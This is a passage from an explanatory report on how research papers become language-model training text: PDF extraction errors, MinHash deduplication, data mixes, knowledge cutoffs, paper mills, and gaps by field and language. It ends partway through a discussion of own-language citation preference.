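# Data quality, representation gaps and knowledge updating in language models trained on scientific literature

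## How research papers become training text

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers show it trillions of words and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Most of those words come from web pages, but some come from research papers and books, which the model partly draws on when it answers a question about physics or medicine.

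Published papers go through many software steps before they shape a model's weights, and three problems arise along the way. Converting PDFs to plain text introduces errors, and incomplete deduplication leaves several copies of the same paper in the collection. Crawlers cannot reach much of the literature and filters discard more, so the training data contains little text from some fields and most languages. The weights don't change after training ends, while researchers continue to publish, correct and retract papers.

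Most of this happens before or during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large text collection. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, on average a little shorter than an English word. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes tokens as short chunks, often just a few characters long. A model well into pretraining should rate "energy" as far more likely than "furniture" to follow the words "mitochondria produce most of the cell's".

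### From the journal page to plain text

An invented but ordinary paper on superconducting films, about 6,000 tokens long, can serve as an example. A journal published it as open access (free to read) in early 2022, and its authors had already posted an earlier version on the preprint server arXiv. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one of the fullest public records of how such a paper becomes training text.

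The first step is to download the papers, and those that are free to read are not always easy to download or free to reuse. Ai2 used a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories, followed sites' instructions for crawlers, and did not bypass paywalls. By December 2024 it had collected 238 million different PDFs. Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *SciLaD*, instead used Unpaywall, an index of legally free papers. They started with 38.9 million entries that had a PDF link and obtained 31.7 million files, losing about six million to incomplete links, landing pages and similar problems. They counted 32.4% of the files as reusable and could identify no licence for 54%.

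Usually, only the abstract of a paywalled paper becomes training text. For example, *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an older collection from Ai2, contains records of 81.1 million English-language papers, with publishers' abstracts for 90% of them and open full text for 10%.

The film paper is free, so it moves on to text extraction. A PDF stores the positions of characters on a page but often little about their reading order. Ai2 used olmOCR, a model that converts pages to plain text, and dropped any document in which it failed on more than one page in 250. Foppiano and colleagues judged that kind of tool too slow for their 500 million pages. Nougat, an earlier model of the type, takes 3.25 seconds a page, or about fifty years for the whole collection on a single graphics card. They instead used Grobid, a lighter program that reads the text already embedded in the PDF. At around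 120 pages a second, it would finish in seven weeks.

Foppiano and colleagues kept captions and running text but left out equations and tables, because how these are extracted depends heavily on how the PDF was made. A sentence such as "the critical temperature follows from equation 3" would be kept without the equation itself. This loss is avoidable where authors have deposited their LaTeX source, the typesetting code behind the PDF. Ai2 includes a separate set of arXiv papers mainly for that reason.

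### Filters and copies

Rules then determine which documents are kept. Ai2 and the training-ready versions of the other two collections keep only English documents, partly for technical reasons. Lo and colleagues removed 15.2 million records that were not mainly in English because Grobid makes fewer errors without them. The table shows each step for Ai2's PDFs.

| Step | What Ai2 removes | Documents left |
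|---|---|---|
| Crawl | | 238 million |
| Language check, spam check, text extraction | Non-English text, spam, files that olmOCR cannot read | 160 million |
| Deduplication | Documents at least 75% similar to another | 156 million |
| Personal data | Bank statements and other papers not meant for the public | 148 million |
| Further quality rules | Remaining non-English text; more than 30% tables; more than 20% numbers | 108 million |

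The largest drop, 78 million documents, has three causes that the report does not separate, so readers cannot tell how much foreign-language science was removed along with the spam. The filter in the last row may also have removed scientific documents, since a limit on tables and digits that removes invoices and price lists could also remove a catalogue of measured spectra.

Deduplication means finding copies and keeping one of each. The usual method, MinHash, cuts each document into overlapping runs of words (five words long in *SciLaD*) and estimates what two documents have in common:

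similarity = runs found in both ÷ runs found in either

At a threshold of 75%, two versions of equal length count as copies if no more than one in seven of their five-word runs differs. Changing a single word alters five runs, so evenly scattered changes to about one word in 35 are enough to stop a journal version from being matched to its preprint. A round of peer review can easily produce that many changes. Translations share almost no runs with their originals, so they aren't detected either. Lo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by grouping records with matching titles or identifiers and choosing one PDF per group, which catches a heavily revised preprint as long as its title stays roughly the same.

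*Olmo 3* describes a search for copies within the web pages and another within the PDFs. Neither search would detect that the arXiv set also contains the film paper as LaTeX source.

### Mixing and next-token training

Papers are one of several sources of training text, and developers must choose the proportion of each. Ai2 trained many very small models, each on a different mix of sources and topics, and fitted an equation that predicts test results from the mix. It then searched for the mix with the best predicted average result. It avoided repeating any source or topic more than about four to seven times. The final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% science PDFs, 6.9% program code, 2.6% mathematical web pages, 0.86% arXiv papers in LaTeX and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

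The percentages don't show how often a given paper appears in training. Ai2 had 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers and put 50.8 billion into the mix, so an average arXiv paper appeared more than twice. It used 805 billion of the 972 billion tokens of science PDFs. The film paper may well have appeared three times, twice as a preprint and once as a journal article.

Such decisions also affect other models trained on the same data. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained a different kind of language model on the same mix but kept repeated passages that Ai2 had marked for removal, because the instructions did not state how to remove them. The marked passages appear in 14.3% of the web documents but make up only 1.6% of the text.

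Then training begins. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this with the token that really follows. The average error is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct next token)

where N is the number of tokens and p the probability the model gave. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 at that point; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6. Lower is better. After each batch of text the program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Ai2's smaller model takes in about four million tokens per batch, so one pass over the film paper amounts to roughly a seven-hundredth of a single adjustment, out of some 1.4 million.

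Training does not put a copy of the paper into the model. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer after training from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. For example, a model with no search tool is using stored knowledge if it replies "about 30 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of gallium.

That knowledge ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. If the journal retracts the film paper in March 2025, a model whose training text ends in December 2024 will keep answering as though the paper had not been retracted. A model can have different cutoffs for different sources. Olmo 3 has four: December 2024 for web pages and PDFs, September 2024 for mathematical pages, April 2023 for arXiv source files and March 2023 for Wikipedia. Its training data could therefore include a physics paper from the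 summer of 2023 as a converted PDF, with any errors the conversion introduced into the equations, but not as clean LaTeX.

### From science models to general models

The first well-known models for scientific text were trained on little besides papers. SciBERT, which Ai2 released in 2019, was trained on papers in Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine. It predicts hidden words instead of continuing a text, and researchers adapted it to labelling tasks such as finding the names of diseases in abstracts. Galactica, which Meta released in 2022, could generate text. It was trained on text from sources including arXiv, PubMed Central, Semantic Scholar and an archive of computational linguistics. Foppiano and colleagues put the collection at about 88 billion tokens and note that neither model's training set is public.

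Researchers still test new collections by comparing models trained on them with SciBERT, but the results need careful interpretation. Foppiano and colleagues trained a model of similar design on *SciLaD* and report an average score of 74.9, against 71.2 for SciBERT. Three quarters of that lead comes from two scores on a single grammar task. On one of them, SciBERT gets 36 in their evaluation but 90 in Lo and colleagues' evaluation, so the testing procedure must account for much of the difference. The comparison is some evidence that freely available papers are good enough to train a model of this type, but it gives little reason to think the new collection is better than SciBERT's.

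General models now train on the kind of scientific text that specialist models like Galactica were trained on. Olmo 3's science PDFs alone contain about nine times as many tokens as Galactica's collection, but they make up less than a seventh of Olmo 3's training text. The share of scientific text relative to other sources now depends on tests that cover far more than science.

Outsiders cannot check whether the leading commercial models have similar proportions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the list of questions also changed, and training data was among the most opaque topics. IBM was the exception, with a score of 95.

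European law now obliges providers to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began in August 2026, but the summaries are less informative than one might expect. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that most providers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, and that none lists the specific sites it crawls. The form that Google (2026) filed for its Gemini 3 Pro models has three bands for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. Anthropic's (2026) filing for Claude Opus 5 gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 and describes the sources as including "most forms of publicly available online data". These details are not enough to work out what share of the training text comes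 from research papers.

Most of the evidence on scientific training text comes from open models such as Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion weights. Applying a result to a commercial model requires assuming that its pipeline is similar, which is plausible for the broad steps but a guess for the details.

### What researchers have listed and what they can measure

*A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 270 training datasets and provides the widest inventory of data problems. It reports that English dominates the accessible literature, that repositories such as PubMed lean towards the life sciences, and that datasets go out of date as findings change. It also notes that datasets are already behind at their cutoff, because peer review and publication delay results by months or years.

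Other entries in the survey's list concern information that papers leave out. Journals favour positive findings, failed experiments go unrecorded, and authors report averages instead of raw measurements. Cleaning the text cannot restore what is missing. The survey also lists datasets that lack records of their origin and formats that need heavy work before a model can use them. It does not list duplicate text as a separate problem and mentions deduplication only as a routine first step. Most of the list is based on inspecting datasets and on argument. For example, the survey states that the dominance of English makes models underperform on work in other languages, but it does not measure by how much.

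The simplest of the four forms of measurement is to count what a collection contains, as Lo and colleagues did with open full texts. Counts are usually reliable, but they cannot show whether the errors or gaps they reveal make a model worse.

Researchers test how data choices affect a model by training models on altered data and comparing them, for instance with and without cleaning. These models are small because training is expensive. Ai2 chose its mix of training data using models of 30 million weights, about a thousandth of the size of its largest model. Models that small often do no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so Ai2 measured the probability they assigned to the right answers. The mix that works best at that scale may not be the best for a much larger model.

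Tests of finished models can include commercial ones, since they need only questions and answers. But they are poor at showing why a model fails. If a model cannot answer questions about a Brazilian soil study, crawlers may have missed the study, a language filter may have removed it, or the model may have been trained on it once and retained nothing. Correct answers can also mislead, because the test questions may have been in the training text, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses such overlap.

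Researchers also compare two ways of updating a model with the same new papers, either by training it further on them or by placing them in its input when a question arrives. The result depends on the choice of questions, because a test that covers only the new papers will miss any damage that further training did to the model's older knowledge.

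## Counts of errors and copies in scientific text collections

Most of what researchers know about errors and copies in scientific text comes from teams that build collections and count what their filters remove. These counts depend on the filter as much as on the text, so readers need to know the filtering method to interpret them.

### Errors in text extraction

A PDF stores little more than the positions of its characters, so extraction software has to work out which characters form words, which lines belong to one column and where a table begins. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes in detail how extraction goes wrong. For this work, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, processed 1.29 billion PDF files from Common Crawl, including reports and manuals as well as papers.

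Common Crawl used to cut off files at one megabyte, which left 26% of PDFs incomplete in one 2023 crawl, but only 2% of web pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million of the incomplete files again and recovered 162 million.

In complete files, tables often came out with misaligned columns or missing headings, so a critical temperature, for example, could end up beside the wrong film. Charts became axis labels and numbers with no sentence around them. Equations are just as easily damaged. For example, 10³ becomes 103 when the exponent loses its raised position.

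Heidenreich, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *PubMed-OCR*, estimated how often pages contain elements that put the text at risk of errors. They ran a layout detector on 40,000 pages of open-access biomedical articles, and it found formulas on 25% of pages, tables on 18%, running headers on 80% and page numbers on 92%. Headers and page numbers can end up in the middle of a sentence that continues on the next page. The percentages are approximate because the detector makes mistakes.

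Software that reads straight across a two-column page joins part of a sentence in the left column to part of another in the right, and the result can look like real scientific text. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri, The Conversation, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. When the papers were digitised, "vegetative" in one column was joined to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through an unrelated translation error, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

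The three researchers then had language models continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 regularly produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still produced it. The researchers suspect that the models picked it up from Common Crawl, but they could not check because the companies do not publish their training data. The test also cannot separate the effect of the two old scans from that of the later papers that repeated the phrase.

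### Parsers and vision models

Extraction tools are broadly either parsers, such as Grobid, or vision models, such as olmOCR, which generate text one token at a time from an image of the page. Vision models handle reading order, tables and mathematics better than parsers do, and they can also read scans that have no embedded text.

Vision-language models used for OCR make errors that a parser cannot. Hugging Face used RolmOCR, an open model related to olmOCR, and found that it sometimes repeated itself until it reached its output limit of 8,192 tokens. On about 0.1% of pages, mostly blank pages and pictures, it generated fluent prose unrelated to the page. For one otherwise blank page with decorative handwriting, it generated three paragraphs about networks in modern society.

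Hugging Face noticed these pages because the invented text always began with "The" and a line break, and used that opening to find and delete the rest. Invented text without such a pattern would have stayed in. The company warns that vision models can also make up names and tables in ways that are hard to detect. This may be the more serious risk for scientific text, because a plausible but wrong number in a table looks the same as a correct one.

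Parsers also introduce errors. Lo and colleagues cite tests in which Grobid scored 0.89 out of 1 both at finding citations in the text and at parsing reference lists, on a measure that counts misses and false finds. It typically erred by mistaking superscripts or equation numbers for citations. Accuracy on citations is weak evidence of accuracy on tables or formulas, so the score cannot serve as an overall error rate to compare with a vision model's.

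Speed differences are easier to measure. The table shows how long each tool would take to process a million pages on one machine, calculated from published speeds.

| Tool | Method | Time for a million pages | Speed measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF | Reads embedded text | 1.3 hours | Hugging Face |
| Grobid | Reads embedded text and labels its structure | 2.3 hours | Foppiano and colleagues |
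| Docling, speeded-up version | Finds the layout with a small model, then reads embedded text | 16 days | Hugging Face |
| RolmOCR | Vision model on a high-end graphics card (H100) | 2.2 days | Hugging Face |
| Nougat | Older vision model on a cheaper graphics card (A10) | 38 days | Foppiano and colleagues |

RolmOCR would cost about $107 per million pages at two dollars an hour for the graphics card, the price *Olmo 3* uses in its cost estimate. Heidenreich and colleagues paid Google's commercial OCR service $1.50 per thousand pages, or $1,500 per million. Cost is therefore no longer a strong argument against using vision models on a few million papers. It still matters for a billion files, and Hugging Face sent only scanned documents to RolmOCR.

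That compromise has a drawback for science. A small classifier decided which files needed OCR by predicting whether they had usable embedded text, regardless of any equations or tables. A recent physics paper has usable embedded text, so it went to the cheaper tool, which is weaker on the equations and tables that matter most in physics.

It is less clear how much the choice of tool affects the finished model. Foppiano and colleagues cite a test by olmOCR's developers in which text from a 2019 version of Grobid gave results comparable to those from olmOCR's text.

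### How audits measure noise

Audits use detectors that flag suspicious patterns, since counting errors exactly would require a correct copy of every document. These detectors also flag some correct text, so a careful audit measures how often they do.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, estimated the error rate in 3.1 billion words of Polish print from 1800 to 1918, mostly newspapers and magazines. Four simple rules flagged words with a symbol inside them, a digit attached to a letter, a capital after a lowercase letter, or four or more letters and no vowel. The rules flagged 1.83% of the scanned words and 0.26% of the words in a collection transcribed by people, which should contain almost no errors. Kocur subtracted the second rate from the first and estimated the true rate at 1.57%. The material is far from modern science, but the method would work on any scanned text.

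The subtraction assumes that the rules raise false alarms equally often in both collections. This is only roughly true, because the transcribed texts use modernised spelling and the scans do not. False alarms also varied widely among the transcribed documents, from none in the median document to 77% of words flagged in the worst.

Kocur then corrected twenty short passages by hand, and the results cast doubt on word-level rates in general. In eleven passages, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine could not be corrected, because lines from two columns alternated or text was missing. The four rules do not detect this damage, because each word can still be spelled correctly. Twenty passages are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share of uncorrectable passages could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds, but even a quarter would be far worse than 1.57%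 suggests.

For loops and blank pages, the best figures come from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection describes the training of its Beam model. Reflection built a detector for pages where the vision model had got stuck, using signs such as repeated lines and endless counting. Because such pages are rare, it tested the detector on a sample with extra risky pages and then weighted the results to represent the whole collection. The detector found 92% of the faulty pages and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, and 89.5% of the pages it flagged were really faulty. These figures are enough to estimate p, the share of all pages with a loop:

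0.92p ÷ (0.92p + 0.0006(1 − p)) = 0.895, so p ≈ 0.0055

That is about one page in 180. The same calculation for Reflection's blank-page detector gives about one in 30. This detector examines the page image, not the extracted text, because a vision model can produce text for an empty page.

Broader definitions of noise give much higher estimates. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe Darwin-Science, a collection of about 900 billion tokens from scientific books and papers. They used a language model to delete garbled passages, page headers, tables of contents and reference lists from the scanned text, and to repair broken formulas. This shortened the text by 20%, but reference lists are noise only for some purposes. Hugging Face tried a stricter grader, which gave a zero to any extract with even one garbled string. Keeping only the extracts with the cleanest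 grade would have removed 64% of the collection.

Filters can remove good data along with noise. Kocur's pipeline deleted lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were made of letters. This removed about a tenth of all lines but 52% of all digits, because tables and price lists fail the test. A similar rule would be a poor choice for papers that report their results in tables.

### How MinHash finds copies

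A collection of 100 million documents contains about five million billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids this by giving each document a short signature and comparing only documents whose signatures partly agree. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large collection of web text, sets out the version that Ai2, Foppiano and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues all adopted. It works as follows:

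1. Cut the document into overlapping runs of five words.
2. Take a hash function, a formula that turns any run of words into an effectively random number. Apply it to every run and keep only the smallest result.
3. Repeat with 111 other hash functions. The 112 smallest numbers form the document's signature.
4. Split the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers.
5. Treat two documents as copies if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.

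The method works because a hash function in effect puts all the runs from both documents in a random order. The two documents get the same smallest number only if the first run in that order appears in both. The chance of this equals the similarity s, the fraction of all runs that appear in both documents.

All 8 numbers in one band therefore agree with probability s⁸, and at least one differs with probability 1 − s⁸. The chance that every one of the 14 bands contains a difference is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. What remains is the chance of catching the pair:

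P(caught) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Other settings give a different curve. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20, which requires far more computation. Hugging Face used 32 bands of 10 for its PDFs because they are longer than web pages.

| Similarity of the pair | 14 bands of 8 | 32 bands of 10 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
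| 0.8 | 92% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The 75% similarity target given by Ai2 and others is approximate. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the method misses nearly a quarter of the pairs that are exactly 75% similar and counts more than half of the pairs that are 70% similar as copies.

Some pipelines add a check on matched pairs. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) estimates each pair's similarity from the full signatures and discards matches below 0.8. Reflection compares the token sequences themselves, but skips this for some very long documents and very repetitive groups. Ai2 has such a check for web pages but not for its PDFs.

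The pipeline then groups matched documents and keeps one from each group. Matches can chain together. If version 1 of a preprint matches version 2, and version 2 matches version 3, all three go into one group even when versions 1 and 3 have little in common.

Measured similarity also depends on the unit of text compared. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* cuts text into runs of five characters, so a changed word affects a smaller share of the runs than it would with five-word runs. If an author replaces one word in 35, the similarity is about 0.75 in five-word runs but roughly 0.92 in five-character runs. A pipeline that uses five-character runs could therefore count two papers as near-identical when one that uses five-word runs would not.

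### A preprint and its journal version

Suppose the paper on superconducting films has 4,500 words, and therefore about 4,500 five-word runs. Between preprint and publication, the authors change 60 scattered words. Each change alters five runs, so the two versions share 4,200 of the 4,800 runs found in either, a similarity of 0.875. The usual setting detects such a pair 99.7% of the time.

If a referee also asks for a control experiment, and the authors cut 300 words and add 600, the versions then share 3,900 of 5,400 runs. The similarity falls to 0.72 and the chance of detecting the pair falls to 66%. After a rewrite that leaves a similarity of 0.5, the chance is 5%.

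Extraction errors can hide a copy even when both versions have the same wording. For example, if the preprint has one column and the journal version has two, the software may mix the journal's columns line by line. With nine words to a line, this destroys the four of every nine runs that cross a line break. The similarity then drops to 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38, and the method catches the pair less than 1% of the time.

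After deduplication, Kocur's collection still contained copies of the same newspaper issues under neighbouring library numbers, with a similarity of about 0.75, and scans of one book from two libraries. Kocur found them with a containment test, which measures the share of a document's runs that occur anywhere in the rest of the collection. Of 2,944 documents set aside for testing, 51 had at least 90% of their runs in the training text.

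Lo and colleagues group papers by title and identifier, a method that does not depend on the wording of the text. *Africa-Papers* (2026), which describes a collection of African research, matches DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles), simplified titles, repository numbers and finally the files themselves. This matching removed 145,421 duplicates before they were saved.

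Lo and colleagues checked 500 of their groups by comparing each group's title and authors with those in the chosen PDF. The titles matched in 93% of the groups and the authors in 89%. This check can find groups that contain the wrong paper, but it can't measure how often two versions of a paper ended up in separate groups, for instance because the authors changed the title.

After grouping versions of a paper, the builders of a collection must also choose which one to keep. Lo and colleagues prefer the version with an open-access PDF and break ties by choosing the one with fuller publisher records. Neither rule favours the later version. If the journal article is behind a paywall and the preprint is free, the collection keeps the preprint, including any mistakes that the authors corrected during peer review.

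### Why removal rates are hard to compare

Published rates of duplicate removal range from about 2% to more than 80%. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, shows that much of this range comes from the stage at which duplicates are counted. Repeated crawls produced 84.9 million PDF downloads, of which 82% were duplicates, leaving 15.0 million distinct files. After text extraction and the removal of very short texts, 13.0 million remained, of which 18% were duplicates, leaving 10.6 million unique texts.

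| Collection | Starting point for the count | Removed as copies | Kind of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* science PDFs | 160 million extracted documents, from files already known to be distinct | 2.3% of documents | Near-duplicates |
| Darwin-Science | Scanned books and papers merged with three existing collections | 22% of documents | Near-duplicates |
| *RefinedGAW* PDFs | 84.9 million downloads | 82% of files | Identical files |
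| *RefinedGAW* PDFs | 13.0 million extracted texts | 18% of texts | Identical texts |
| Hugging Face's PDFs | Extracted text after language checks | About half | Identical texts |
| Beam, science web pages | Pages left after removal of identical texts | 42.3% of tokens | Near-duplicates |

Darwin-Science and Olmo 3 both removed near-duplicates using 14 bands of 8 hashes, but Darwin-Science lost nearly ten times as large a share. The most likely reason is overlap between its sources. Qin and colleagues built Darwin-Science from their own scans, PubMed Central, arXiv and *S2ORC*, and *S2ORC* lists 4.7 million papers with a PubMed Central ID and 1.7 million with an arXiv ID. Many papers must have entered two or three times. For Olmo 3, Ai2 removed near-duplicates within a single crawl.

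A low rate can also mean that the method missed copies, and the rate alone does not show which explanation is right. At Ai2's rate of 2.3%, deduplication removed about four million documents, a very small part of the 130 million lost between the crawl and the final collection. Foppiano and colleagues report that filtering and deduplication together halved their 20 million English articles, but they do not give separate figures for the two steps. They also deduplicated each batch of files separately, which would leave copies in different batches untouched.

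The order of the steps also affects the reported rate of copies. Ai2 checks the language of files with embedded text before it looks for copies, but scans in other languages can remain until a later filter. A team that removed those scans earlier would look for copies among fewer files and report a different rate for the same papers.

A high removal rate is not always a good sign. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) argue that deleting repeated passages breaks up books. From 983,000 scanned volumes in Harvard's library, they deleted only pages that appeared twice within one volume, usually because someone had scanned the same page again. They kept repeated paragraphs and labelled them so that users can decide what to do with them. This seems sensible for science too, where a repeated paragraph may be a standard description of a method that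 the paper needs to make sense. Only training experiments can show how much the remaining copies affect a model.

### Bad papers in clean text

None of these steps checks whether a paper is true. Reflection's filters measure length, repetition and OCR confidence, and a fabricated study can pass all of them. Fabricated papers may even score well, since they are often fluent and follow the standard structure of an article.

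Paper mills are businesses that produce fake manuscripts and sell authorship of them. In *How big is science's fake-paper problem?* (*Nature*, 2023), Richard Van Noorden reported an analysis by Adam Day, who develops software to detect such papers. Day found that 1.5% to 2% of all papers published in 2022 closely resembled known paper-mill products, rising to about 3% in biology and medicine. The true share could be higher or lower, because some of these papers may be genuine and the analysis would miss mills that use a new style. The growth in suspected papers is more worrying than their current share. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles about every 15 years. Journals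 later retract some of these papers, but by then copies can already be in the training data.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) compares word frequencies in recent PubMed abstracts with those predicted from earlier years. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delves", became abruptly more common after the release of ChatGPT. From this excess, the paper estimates that language models helped write at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The figure is a lower bound because a model can write an abstract without using any of these words. It reflects writing style and cannot be used to judge whether the research is sound, since many authors use a chatbot only to correct their English.

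Preprint servers have the same problem but screen papers less. arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. The cap, which arXiv called a stopgap in response to AI, does not test the quality of papers.

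The age of a collection now affects its quality. The arXiv source files in Olmo 3's training data end in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so they contain little AI-written text. Extending them to 2026 will add three years of research, but a model will have written or helped to write a much larger share of those papers.

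## Which fields, languages and papers the collections leave out

Many papers never reach a collection, and they differ from those that do in subject, language and country. Measuring this gap requires comparing what a collection holds with what researchers have published. The published total is hard to count because the indexes that list publications also have gaps, often for the same kinds of papers.

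### Shares by field

Some gaps come from the choice of sources. Many training collections rely on arXiv and PubMed Central, which contain little work in history or law. arXiv holds more than 2.4 million papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and PubMed Central covers only biomedicine and the life sciences.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count by field. It describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from thirty sources. One source is a set of 6.3 million papers from peS2o, a version of *S2ORC* prepared for training language models. Semantic Scholar's software assigned each paper to one or more of 23 fields. Papers average about 1.5 fields each, so the shares add up to well over 100%. The table shows 14 of the fields.

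| Field | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2,459,000 | 39.1% |
| Biology | 1,527,000 | 24.3% |
| Environmental science | 1,001,000 | 15.9% |
| Engineering | 661,000 | 10.5% |
| Computer science | 465,000 | 7.4% |
| Physics | 415,000 | 6.6% |
| Economics | 187,000 | 3.0% |
| Sociology | 139,000 | 2.2% |
| Mathematics | 136,000 | 2.2% |
| Political science | 107,000 | 1.7% |
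| History | 37,000 | 0.6% |
| Law | 31,000 | 0.5% |
| Philosophy | 28,000 | 0.4% |
| Art | 27,000 | 0.4% |

There are 89 medical papers for every one in philosophy. Medicine is a far larger field, so much of this imbalance would remain even in a complete collection. Darwin-Science probably has a similar balance among its papers, since it draws on much the same sources, though its scanned books may offset the imbalance a little.

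*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of 30 researchers and dataset builders, attributes the shortage of social science and humanities texts to different norms in those fields. Humanities scholars also publish much of their work as books, and recent books are hard to obtain, which probably adds to the shortage. Kandpal and colleagues got 12 gigabytes of usable text from the Directory of Open Access Books, an index of 94,000 peer-reviewed titles, compared with 183 gigabytes from peS2o and 147 gigabytes from PubMed Central.

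Old books are easier to use because their copyright has expired, which in the United States applies to books from before 1929. Common Corpus, another open collection, kept only titles from before 1884 for many of its European sources. A model trained on such collections would learn from a good deal of nineteenth-century history writing and some recent open-access articles, but little from the years between. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books from 1929 to 1989 are also free to use because nobody renewed their copyright. Baack and colleagues report that EleutherAI, a non-profit lab that helped build the Common Pile, has identified roughly 500,000 candidates but does not know how many have usable scans.

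The number of papers in a collection is also a poor guide to its share of a model's training data. When Kandpal and colleagues trained their own models, they used the peS2o and arXiv papers six times each and PubMed Central once. PubMed Central had 7.5 times as much text as arXiv but supplied only a quarter more training tokens.

A small share of tokens also does not prove that a model will be weak in a field. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and found that the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality, as measured by test scores. But those tests covered general knowledge and common sense, so they cannot show whether 28,000 papers are enough for philosophy. Finding out would require testing a finished model on philosophy questions.

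### How much research is not in English

Researchers often repeat the claim that about 98% of scientific articles are in English. *Science Across Languages* (Kleidermacher and Zou, 2025) opens with this figure and cites a 2017 paper by Weishu Liu, who studied Web of Science, a selective index of journals.

A much broader count gives a lower figure. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025) examined 87.6 million articles and conference papers from 1990 to 2023 and found that English's share fell from 93.9% to 85.5% over that period. Their study, *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, appeared in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* in 2026. It used records from Dimensions, a large publication database, and language labels from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

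The two figures imply very different amounts of missing work. If the 5.0 million English papers in 2023 made up 98% of the total, about 100,000 papers that year were in other languages. If they made up 85.5%, about 850,000 were.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each index covers. Scopus, another major index, contains literature with English titles and abstracts, according to NCSES's *Technical Appendix*, which documents the data behind official US science statistics, so a journal that publishes entirely in Portuguese would be missing. Dimensions and OpenAlex have broader coverage, but both build on Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs. Pradier and colleagues cite a survey of Latin American journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals, in which 54% had no permanent identifier. Many Asian journals have DOIs from other agencies, so these databases are less likely to cover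 them.

The 85.5% is therefore probably too high as well, especially since OpenAlex often labels papers in other languages as English. Chinese is the largest unknown, and Pradier and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions about it. *Anglicization of science in China*, a study in *Research Evaluation*, covers 2.2 million publications from projects supported by a single funder, China's main natural science fund. It found that 33.8% of them, about 750,000 papers, were in Chinese.

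Better indexing also explains some of the fall in the English share since 1990, but publishing itself changed in at least one country, Indonesia. The Indonesian-language share of publications rose from almost nothing to 2.69% in 2023, while the French share fell to about 1%. In 2014 the Indonesian government ordered universities to make their scientific publications free to read, and the country's journals widely adopted free publishing software.

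The study also gives a similar but separate figure for references. Of the 1.48 billion references in these papers, 98.89% point to documents in English. Even in Indonesia and Brazil, the share is at least 92%. One could argue that English-only training loses little, because the training data would include most of the literature that other researchers build on.

That argument is reasonable for physics but weaker for research communities that cite their own work. Pradier and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

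own-language preference = share of references to papers in the same language ÷ that language's share of all publications

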